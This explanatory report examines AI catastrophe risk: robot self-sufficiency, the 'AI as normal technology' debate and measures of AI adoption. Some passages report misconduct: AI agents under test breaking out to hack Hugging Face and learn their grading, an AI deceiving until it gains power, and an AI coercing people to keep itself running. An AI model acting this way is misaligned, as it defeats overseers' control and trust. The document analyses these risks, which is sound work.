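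RAND's fourth requirement is less demanding than full self-sufficiency. To cause extinction, an AI would only have to keep working until the last survivors died. It might manage that with stored fuel, solar panels and spare parts, even if it could never make another chip. AI might therefore be able to meet RAND's requirement much earlier than the date estimated for full self-sufficiency.

Forecasts of when, or whether, AI will become fully self-sufficient differ widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR says it is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

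Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the main problem is robots' control software, which is improving quickly. Lee stresses the hardware. Human hands have a fine sense of touch and can heal, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a robot may need frequent repairs. He also expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and pay a person to do the rest, because this is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything.

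Factory trials offer some support for Lee's position. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes humanoid robots that load parts at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. They take 35 to 40 seconds per part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. Their success rate is above 98 per cent, but a 2 per cent failure rate would still leave someone to deal with 1,200 failures over 60,000 parts. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* reports that a factory in Shanghai already uses robotic arms for the more delicate work of installing memory cards in servers.

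The number of robots is growing fast from a small base. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, most of them unable to do much useful work. Shipments reached nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, according to IDC research figures cited by City News Service. The present supply of precision gearboxes for robot joints would limit production to about 500,000 a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think output could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. Their estimate assumes that people still run the factories. Robots that helped build other robots could eventually speed up production.

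The durability of robots matters as much as factory output. Suppose an AI population needed 20 million working robots. If each lasted four years, factories would have to replace 5 million a year, which is within the range Denain and Rivière consider plausible. If each lasted six months, they would have to replace 40 million. Better repairs could therefore bring self-sufficiency closer even if production did not grow.

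AI data centres typically employ only 15 to 300 workers, according to an analysis cited in Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs*. Meta is testing robots that plug in cables and press power buttons, though TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports that the cable robots work under human supervision and that staff complain about how long some robots spend charging. Even if these trials succeed, AI will depend on the much larger workforce in power generation, mining and manufacturing.

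Chip factories may be the hardest part to replace. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because workers know many things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this work, and that a more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks very advanced AI might bypass ordinary robots by designing tiny machines that copy themselves. Lee expects such machines would take decades to develop.

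Samsung aims to fully or almost fully automate its global factory network by 2030, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026), a Russian newspaper article that cites Bloomberg. Humanoids would work on assembly lines and AI agents would supervise them. The plan doesn't show that the technology will work, and the article notes that humanoids still need people. If enough suppliers succeeded, though, the result could be what *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes as an industrial base that grows itself. Machines would extract materials and build more robots, factories and power plants, and a shortage of human workers would not slow them down.

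Dependence on people can also shrink long before it disappears. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) makes this point about a machine-run industry in space, which it suggests could be nearly achievable within several decades to a century. Cotra guesses that AI systems on Earth currently need tens of millions of people to sustain them, though nobody has made a detailed count. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might coerce or recruit enough people to keep itself running. Lee doubts that it could fall so far soon, because mines, cables and power lines are spread across the world and each needs someone nearby. But he thinks AI could direct human workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them.

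## The view that slow adoption gives society time to adapt

Timothy B. Lee expects robots to take decades to replace the people who keep AI running. Some researchers think AI as a whole will spread slowly, however capable it becomes, giving people time to discover its dangers and build defences.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, make the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to spread as those did, over decades, with people still in control of it.

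Their central premise is that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, not when they develop it. A model that could do an accountant's work changes little until someone turns it into a product and firms reorganise their work around it. How fast laboratories make progress therefore matters less than how fast organisations change.

### Speed limits at each stage

In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages, each with an example from programming. Different obstacles slow each stage.

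| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | The time people need to learn a tool's uses and risks |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | The need to change organisations, professional norms and laws |

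Factory electrification shows how long adaptation can take. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity, and factory owners who installed it gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more freedom, and changed how they hired and trained people. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so firms in many industries had to experiment.

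Self-driving cars show how safety concerns slow product development. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. But their development took more than two decades, because a mistake can kill someone and developers could expand each round of testing only a little beyond the last. In other industries, much of the knowledge AI would need is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the loop in each sector or even each firm.

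Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these limits are strictest where errors do the most harm. They had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, in order to make decisions about them. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models are harder to check, as hospitals found with a tool from the software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so it had partly learned to detect diagnoses that doctors had already made.

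The sepsis tool is good evidence that hospitals have reason to be cautious, but weaker evidence that their caution works, since they were using the tool when it failed. Doctors could still diagnose sepsis without it, but a similar error would be far more dangerous in a system that people could no longer do without.

Deccan Herald's *AI adoption* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and one of AI's strongest supporters, called the technology's spread "surprisingly slow" in early 2026.

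### What slow diffusion means for catastrophe

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society will come to depend on AI gradually, one sector at a time. Suppose AI enters one new sector each year and regulators need three years to make its use there safe. Then three sectors would lack adequate safeguards at any time. If AI entered 20 sectors in the same year, all 20 would lack them at once.

Gradual spread also lets people learn from small failures. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. People can learn this way only if they survive the first failures, which they would not have done if the first nuclear test had ignited the atmosphere.

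A shared supplier can also undo the protection that sector-by-sector adoption gives, because one fault could reach even the sectors with good rules. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, giving the example of an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They also cite the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. They therefore want many competing AI systems.

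Slow change is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, which could take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control because badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable, and because more and more human work will consist of directing and checking AI. But the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe could push firms to remove human checks once AI worked well without them.

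### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think companies should bear the main responsibility for preventing accidents, with regulation where the market gives them too little reason to do so. They treat an arms race as a familiar version of the same problem, in which competitors cut safety to get ahead. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies did this until regulation made them pay for the harm. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was the most cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

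Such pressure works best when people can trace harm to its source. A car crash damages the manufacturer's reputation at once, but researchers still dispute how much harm social media does. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulators were slow to act on social media and that some uses of AI will resemble it. They also accept that very rapid adoption could leave regulators too little time, though they had seen no example of this in high-stakes work.

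"AI as Normal Technology" argues that countries have little reason to race to adopt unsafe AI, because the accidents would mainly harm the country that allowed them. It compares AI to nuclear technology, where states raced to build weapons but not power stations. However, the paper leaves out the most dangerous part of this comparison by excluding military AI, on the grounds that it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. Its argument therefore doesn't cover a case such as a faulty AI warning system starting a nuclear war.

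On misuse, they argue that developers cannot build a model that refuses every harmful request, because the harm often depends on facts the model does not have. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender is a marketer or someone trying to steal passwords. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training protect people no matter who wrote the message. In biology, the equivalent defences are controls on materials and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

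Narayanan and Kapoor consider misalignment the most speculative risk. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make as many as possible. They reply that nobody would give such a system that much power. If a robot sent to buy paperclips ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important.

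This reply is persuasive for an AI that misunderstands instructions, but much less persuasive for one that behaves well only until it has enough power to behave otherwise. Such an AI would pass each test, and people would trust it more each time. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI to look for deception, and add defences outside the model. Slow adoption gives developers more time for this work, but it does not ensure that their methods will succeed.

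### Why the argument about jobs does not cover misuse

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is normal. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs, since American unemployment was below 5 per cent and growth was about average. He disagreed about safety, because AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its makers do not expect.

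In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply that the Knight First Amendment Institute published the same month, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that slow diffusion supports their claim about jobs, while their claim about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Before a bank can replace its clerks with AI, it must test the system, change its procedures and satisfy regulators, but a criminal using AI to rob the bank can skip these steps.

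Someone could use AI to cause a catastrophe before it has spread through society. The attackers need access to it, but their victims, such as the users of a power grid, need not use it. Wide adoption is necessary only when the harm comes from people relying on AI or from AI replacing their work.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay sceptical of predictions of AI doom, also accepts that governments, criminals and other groups could do terrible damage with software that has no autonomy.

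The argument about misuse therefore depends on defenders keeping up with attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that, for years, programs have found software flaws far faster than people can. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems.

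Proponents of this view admit that the transition may be rough. In the early years of the internet, attackers briefly had such an advantage that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. AI could give attackers an advantage again, and schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies have weak defences.

The slowness of organisations supports this view's argument about jobs but weakens its argument about misuse, because the same procedures that delay a hospital's use of AI can delay its repair of a security flaw. Microsoft's security release for November 2026 addressed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). Defenders benefit from finding flaws before attackers do, but busy staff must still test and install the fixes, and a rushed fix can break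 the system it was meant to protect.

Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer stronger defences to strict limits on who can have powerful AI. Governments can control the scarce materials for nuclear weapons, but the methods for building AI are widely known. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best. If a government relied mainly on restricting access, one discovery that made models cheaper to train could leave it unprepared.

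### Objections from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to improve itself rapidly within two to ten years and to overcome most of the limits described above. Its 2025 critique, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also gives reasons to expect fast adoption before that happens.

One objection is that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how quickly AI is adopted. In 2025, Grok, the AI built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update that, according to the critique, its developers had not tested. The company soon put Grok back into service, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. People can also adopt AI without their institution's approval. A hospital may take years to buy a prediction tool, but a doctor can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan today.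 The critique cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

The critique adds that adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces matters far more than adoption by others. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models. If they used AI to build much more capable AI, the new AI could help them get past other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to remove rules. In this scenario, AI could become dangerous while most hospitals and factories had barely changed.

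The AI Futures Project also denies that the long development of self-driving cars shows a fixed limit. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a system that learned as efficiently from experience would not need two decades. Faster learning is therefore possible, but a developer would still have to convince regulators and passengers that the system was safe.

Another dispute concerns how to treat uncertain risks. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research could show that it is zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast such risks with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from events that have not happened yet. One objection in the critique is that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. Another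 example in the critique is from early March 2020, when some people thought a global coronavirus pandemic too uncertain to worry about because the forecast relied on unproven assumptions. Uncertainty about whether a risk exists is a reason to study it, but preparation may come too late if it waits for an answer.

### The authors' replies

In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that diffusion depends on how many people use a product, for how long and for what, not on how many people it is released to. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

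They also argue that doctors use AI mostly for mundane tasks, such as transcribing dictated notes. In one survey, about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Doctors remain liable for malpractice, which discourages them from handing decisions to a chatbot.

On self-improvement, they reply that many of the limits on AI are external, so better technical design cannot remove them. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the problems this causes. They accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. They also say that a reader can accept their economic argument without accepting their safety argument.

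These replies are strong evidence that hospitals and other cautious institutions have not already handed their decisions to AI. They are a much weaker answer to the point about a few powerful adopters, because an AI company can run a new model on its own computers without waiting for hospitals, factories or air traffic controllers to change.

### Revisions in 2026

In the summer of 2026, news emerged that AI agents had caused harm before their developers released them. In the most prominent case, hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing a test got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they would be graded.

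In September, Narayanan and Kapoor responded with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They concede that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while developers build and test AI, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. The first concession weakens their original premise that risks arise mainly from deployment, because an agent can escape during a test, before it has any customers.

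They maintain that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They also think the incidents support their expectation that dangerous behaviour will appear gradually, because the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. The incidents show that warnings can come early, but are weaker evidence that every dangerous system will give a warning, since people are most likely to discover the agents that hide badly.

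In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society, even though they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They now plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research on AI, which would give early warning of self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. But they note that AI has advanced rapidly on research tasks where success is easy to check, and that a company might speed up its work a great deal with those alone.

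Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more critical of how little society prepares. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (October 2026), they reject warnings that AI could end humanity but agree that governments spend far too little on defences against catastrophe. They think that cascading failures could bring down almost the whole internet for an extended period and that security experts have barely studied this. Pandemics show that a long warning does not guarantee preparation. A 2019 report by a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. Since the 2009 influenza pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations, most of which governments never carried out.

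## How broadly a technology is used, and how to measure it

Whether AI has spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, depends on what researchers count. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18 per cent of firms used AI, but 78 per cent of the workforce worked at firms that used it. In a survey of individuals, 41 per cent of workers said they used generative AI in their jobs.

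Breadth covers both how widely and how deeply people use a technology, and the kind of breadth that matters depends on the pathway to catastrophe. The relevant measure is how much work AI does without people when assessing gradual disempowerment, and how much people depend on a shared system for survival when assessing the risk of that system failing.

| Measure | Usual source | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
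| Share of firms | Surveys of managers, or records of payments to AI companies | How much each firm uses AI, and for what |
| Share of workers | Surveys of workers | AI that runs in the background |
| Hours of use | Surveys, or AI companies' records | Systems that need nobody's time, and how much each hour matters |
| Share of tasks exposed | Ratings of which tasks AI could do | Whether anyone uses AI for those tasks |
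| Share of tasks done without a person | Trials on real projects, and surveys about automation | In trials, whether firms use AI this way; in surveys, how closely people check its work |
| Use within essential services | Mostly broad sector surveys | Which functions would stop without AI |

### Share of firms

The US Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a rate of AI use of 19.8 per cent for the period ending 3 May 2026. According to the news site TechInformed, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis puts the rate at just over 21 per cent for the second quarter.

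A firm counts as a user if it used AI for any business function in the previous two weeks. A bakery that made one poster with a chatbot therefore counts the same as a bank that has automated its lending.

Small changes in a survey's wording can greatly change the measured rate of use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses only about AI used to produce goods or services, which left out marketing and accounting. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, compares the rate of 10 per cent in September with 17.3 per cent in November, after the change. In manufacturing, the new wording added 7.5 percentage points to a rate of less than 5 per cent, because managers could now report uses that the old question excluded, not because AI had suddenly spread through factories in two months.

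*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. In a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, an average of 69 per cent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives chose from a list that included text generation, data processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles. Text generation was the most common use, at 41 per cent of firms. More than 90 per cent of executives said that AI had not changed employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89 per cent said it had not changed productivity, so most of the firms that used AI had seen little effect on either.

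Part of the gap between the surveys comes from whether researchers count firms or their workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 per cent of American firms but employ 56.2 per cent of workers. If only those firms used AI, 0.9 per cent of firms would use it, but 56.2 per cent of workers would work for one that did. Yotzov and colleagues report the American result, 78 per cent, as a share of firms, but Allen explains that it is weighted by employment.

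The Census Bureau's data suggest that employment weighting explains only a minor part of the gap between the American surveys, although Allen thinks the choice of sample and unit is probably the main reason they disagree. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) calculates that weighting by employment raises the Census rate from 18 to 32 per cent, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. The other 46 must come from differences in the questions, the firms that take part or the people who answer. Allen notes that senior executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI. The Census survey has a weakness too, since only about 10 per cent of the businesses contacted for its AI questions replied.

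Some widely reported figures come from groups that do not represent firms in general. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its training programme for small businesses. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86 per cent used AI. Owners who join a training programme are probably keener than most to try new tools, but only 18 per cent of the AI users, or about 15 per cent of the whole group, said they had fully integrated it into their core operations.

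Payment records don't depend on what people remember or want to admit. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses data from Ramp, which handles business spending. More than half of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI in September 2026. The records leave out free tools and AI features inside other software, yet the rate is more than twice the Census Bureau's, possibly because Ramp's customers use more AI than other firms do.

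In Britain, payment records give a far lower rate of AI use among small businesses than surveys do. TechRadar's *UK small businesses are spending big on Anthropic* reports that 12.8 per cent of small and medium-sized firms pay for AI tools, based on data from the credit card provider Capital on Tap. TechRadar's *UK SMBs are now using more AI than their American counterparts* reports that 88 per cent of small businesses in a survey by the software company Intuit said they used AI regularly. ITPro's *OpenAI says AI tools are paying dividends for small businesses* gives British figures of 54 per cent of firms, from a British Chambers of Commerce study, and eight in ten small businesses, from an OpenAI survey.

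Free tools could explain much of the difference. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 73 per cent of AI users used only free tools or spent less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). A business may also pay with another company's card. The highest British figures come from companies that sell AI products, which is another reason to check whom they surveyed and what they counted as use.

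### Share of workers and hours of use

Workers know about their own use of AI, including use their managers have not noticed, but they may not know about a system that screens invoices or plans deliveries in the background.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares the rates of AI use that workers and firms reported in 31 European countries in 2024. The correlation between the two rates was 0.87 out of a maximum of 1, so the countries where many firms reported using AI were mostly those where many workers did. This does not mean that the two rates were similar, because the correlation would be 1 even if the workers' rate were exactly half the firms' rate in every country.

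When the researchers divided the countries by industry, some industries had high rates of AI use among firms but low rates among workers, probably because the AI runs in background systems. Fewer had the opposite pattern, probably because staff had started using chatbots on their own. Bonney and colleagues similarly find in the American data that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 per cent of firms, although only 18 per cent of firms reported using AI in a business function.

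Both kinds of survey can put occasional and constant users in the same group, so the reported adoption rate depends on how much use counts as adoption. In the American survey of individuals that Allen cites, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI at work, 35 per cent had done so in the previous week, and 12 per cent had done so every day that week. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 88 per cent of small businesses had used AI at some point, 74 per cent used it at least occasionally, and 44 per cent used it frequently.

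Hours of use give a better idea of how deeply a technology is used. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. AI companies' records can show use in more detail. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) examines records from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for workplaces, and finds that people in many kinds of job and at all levels of seniority used it, though some far more than others. Such records do not depend on people's memory, but they cover only one product at firms that have already bought it.

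The number of hours people spend using a technology is a poor measure of how much they depend on it. People spend almost no time on a fraud filter that checks every card payment, but shops might be unable to accept cards without it. A surgeon may rely more on five minutes of advice from an AI system than a copywriter relies on a whole day of its suggestions.

### Tasks exposed to AI

Some researchers estimate AI's potential use at work rather than its actual use. They list the tasks in each occupation and rate how far AI could help with each task or take it over. They call tasks that meet a chosen standard "exposed" to AI.

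The result depends heavily on the rater. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) had two of Anthropic's AI models, Sonnet and Haiku, rate how far people could delegate 18,796 tasks to AI agents. Both followed the same written instructions, but Sonnet's ratings put the share of delegable tasks at 35.3 per cent and Haiku's at 51.4 per cent. Random variation does not explain the gap. When the models rated 100 tasks again, Sonnet gave the same rating for 95 and Haiku for 87. Haiku consistently rated tasks as more delegable, and repeating the ratings would not show which model was right.

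Exposure is also different from use, as *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) points out. If an AI system could write four-fifths of a hospital's discharge letters but the hospital forbids it, that work is exposed even though AI does none of it. An assessor can use exposure ratings to judge where AI might replace human work next, but not how much would stop working today if AI failed.

### Work done without a person

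A more direct approach is to give AI a complete piece of work and see whether a client would accept the result. The Remote Labor Index does this with 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects cover 23 fields and represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional produced for the same brief. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

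Anthropic's Fable 5 has the best published score, 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is about 38 of the 240 projects, compared with six for the best system when the index began. Two other recent models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored 8.3 and 6.3 per cent. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, so the best current model can probably do more.

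Human judges are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge. It had matched the human verdicts on older AI models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, nearly three times its true score. One project shows how this can happen. GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply a realistic picture of it. It used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file to discover this, and AI systems are still bad at using 3D software.

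Models on the index also did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They failed at some work that a skilled person can do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours. These results give little support to the idea that AI will automate short jobs first and long ones later.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tested models on its staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Both results can be true, because a model can earn marks for a well-organised draft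 that someone still needs to correct before publication.

A perfect score on tests like the Remote Labor Index would not prove that AI could take over a whole profession. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, explain that the tasks in these tests are well defined and mostly self-contained. An architect also has to find out what a client wants, deal with planning officials and respond when the builder finds a problem. The tests also cover only computer work, so they do not show whether AI could repair a power line or care for a patient.

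Surveys suggest that few firms let AI work without people. Bonney and colleagues find that 66 per cent of American firms with AI use it only to help people with tasks. The other 34 per cent amount to about 6 per cent of all firms. Of the firms that had replaced some tasks, 71 per cent had replaced only a small number. Two per cent of firms had cut jobs because of AI. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that 6 per cent of AI users at small American businesses automated workflows with minimal human involvement.

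The European figures are similar. According to *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026), 42 per cent of the small and medium-sized firms surveyed used AI or software that helps to manage staff, though that software may not contain AI. Only 2 per cent had fully automated their decisions.

These answers depend on what counts as human involvement. If a clerk approves 300 of an AI system's recommendations an hour, the clerk spends an average of 12 seconds on each. The firm can truthfully say that a person makes every decision, although the clerk may have time to catch only the most obvious mistakes.

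### Differences between sectors, firm sizes and countries

AI adoption is highest in sectors that mostly handle information. According to the Census Bureau, 39.7 per cent of firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI in May 2026, compared with 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance and about 14 per cent in retail. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that agriculture, transport and construction lag nationally. In Ramp's payment records, the information sector ranks first and finance second, while health care, construction, and hotels and restaurants rank lowest.

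Small gaps between sectors may not be real. Goldschlag gives standard errors of 1 to 3 percentage points for the Census Bureau's sector rates. With a standard error of 3 points, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 6 points either way, so a sector measured at 14 per cent could easily have a higher true rate than one measured at 18 per cent.

Firms use AI more often for office work than for production. The Census Bureau asked about 15 business functions, and 57 per cent of firms with AI used it in three or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common, with 52 per cent of firms with AI using it there, while production, distribution and sourcing supplies were among the least common.

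Larger firms are more likely to use AI. In May 2026 the rate was 37 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees and below 20 per cent among those with four or fewer. The Census data charted by Dror Poleg show much the same pattern in August. Bonney and colleagues find rates of 50 to 60 per cent in the largest information, finance and professional services firms.

Size alone can produce part of this difference, because a large firm has more people who might use AI. Suppose each worker has a 1 per cent chance of using it, independently of the others. The chance that a firm has at least one user is then 4.9 per cent with five workers and 92 per cent with 250. The larger firm would be far more likely to be counted as an adopter, even though its workers were no more likely to use AI.

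Comparisons between countries have similar problems. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives the same questions in four countries and found rates of 78 per cent in the United States, 71 in the United Kingdom, 65 in Germany and 59 in Australia. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) cites work by Bick and colleagues that also finds large gaps between the United States and Europe. Differences in management, the mix of firms and workers' characteristics partly explain these gaps. But in Intuit's later survey of small businesses, British firms were ahead of American ones.

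AI use can also vary widely within a country. In OpenAI's British survey, 93 per cent of small businesses in London used AI in their daily operations, while 26 per cent of those in Yorkshire and the Humber did not use it at all. The gap is at least 19 points, as large as the one Yotzov and colleagues found between the United States and Australia. All four countries in that study are rich, so their average is a poor guide to how widely the rest of the world uses AI.

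### Essential services

General business surveys are least informative about the sectors that matter most for a catastrophe caused by dependence: electricity, water, food, health care, payments and defence. The Census survey excludes farms and, because it covers only businesses, the armed forces and the water systems that local governments run. For the parts of agriculture it does cover, Bonney and colleagues withheld the employment-weighted rate because of doubts about the data.

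The sectors are also too broad. The 33.9 per cent rate for finance and insurance covers both home insurers and payment processors. Allen points out that drug companies count as manufacturers and life sciences research firms count as professional services. The rate for health care therefore leaves out some of the companies that hospitals depend on.

Even an accurate adoption rate for electricity companies would not show what they used AI for. A company that uses AI to write letters to customers counts the same as one that uses it to balance supply and demand on the grid. An AI failure might black out a city in the second case but would only delay letters in the first.

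Counting the firms that use a technology is especially misleading when one firm handles most of an industry's activity. Suppose a country has 1,000 payment companies but every payment passes through one of them. If that company alone relies on AI, only 0.1 per cent of the firms use it, but every payment depends on it.

The low rates in health care, production and distribution suggest that American businesses in 2026 relied on AI more to sell goods than to make or deliver them. This is mildly reassuring about the food supply, for instance, but the average could be low even if a few vital control rooms could not operate without AI.

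A few surveys come closer to measuring dependence. The US Chamber of Commerce asked small businesses what would happen if they had less access to AI. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* reports that 78 per cent of businesses using AI said this would slow their growth and 75 per cent said it would hurt their profits. These losses would not necessarily stop a business from serving its customers.

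For *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade surveyed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April 2026. It asked separately about the share of staff who use AI, which parts of the business use it and how often, how important it is, and how far people oversee it. Regulators of essential services could run a similar survey and also ask what would stop if the AI stopped working and how long staff could keep the service going without it.

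### Two economies with the same average

An assessor who sees only the average adoption of a technology cannot tell whether it is used a little in every sector or heavily in a few. For example, AI might do 20 per cent of the work in each of an economy's ten equal-sized sectors. In another economy with ten equal-sized sectors, it might do all the work in electricity and payments and none in the other eight. Average adoption is 20 per cent in both.

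Suppose all the AI stops and nobody has a backup. Every sector needs electricity and payments, and each can produce only as much as its scarcest input allows. In Economy A, every sector falls to 80 per cent of normal output. In Economy B, electricity and payments fall to zero, so the other eight sectors stop too, although none of them uses AI.

Weighting each sector by how much depends on it reveals the difference. Let a_i be the share of sector i's work that AI does, and w_i be the number of sectors that would stop if sector i stopped completely. Weighted breadth is then:

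(w_1·a_1 + w_2·a_2 + … + w_10·a_10) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_10)

Electricity and payments each have a weight of 10, because all ten sectors stop without them. For simplicity, the other eight sectors each have a weight of 1, so the weights add up to 28. Economy B scores (10 + 10)/28, or 71 per cent. Economy A still scores 20 per cent, because its rate is the same in every sector, so the weights make no difference.

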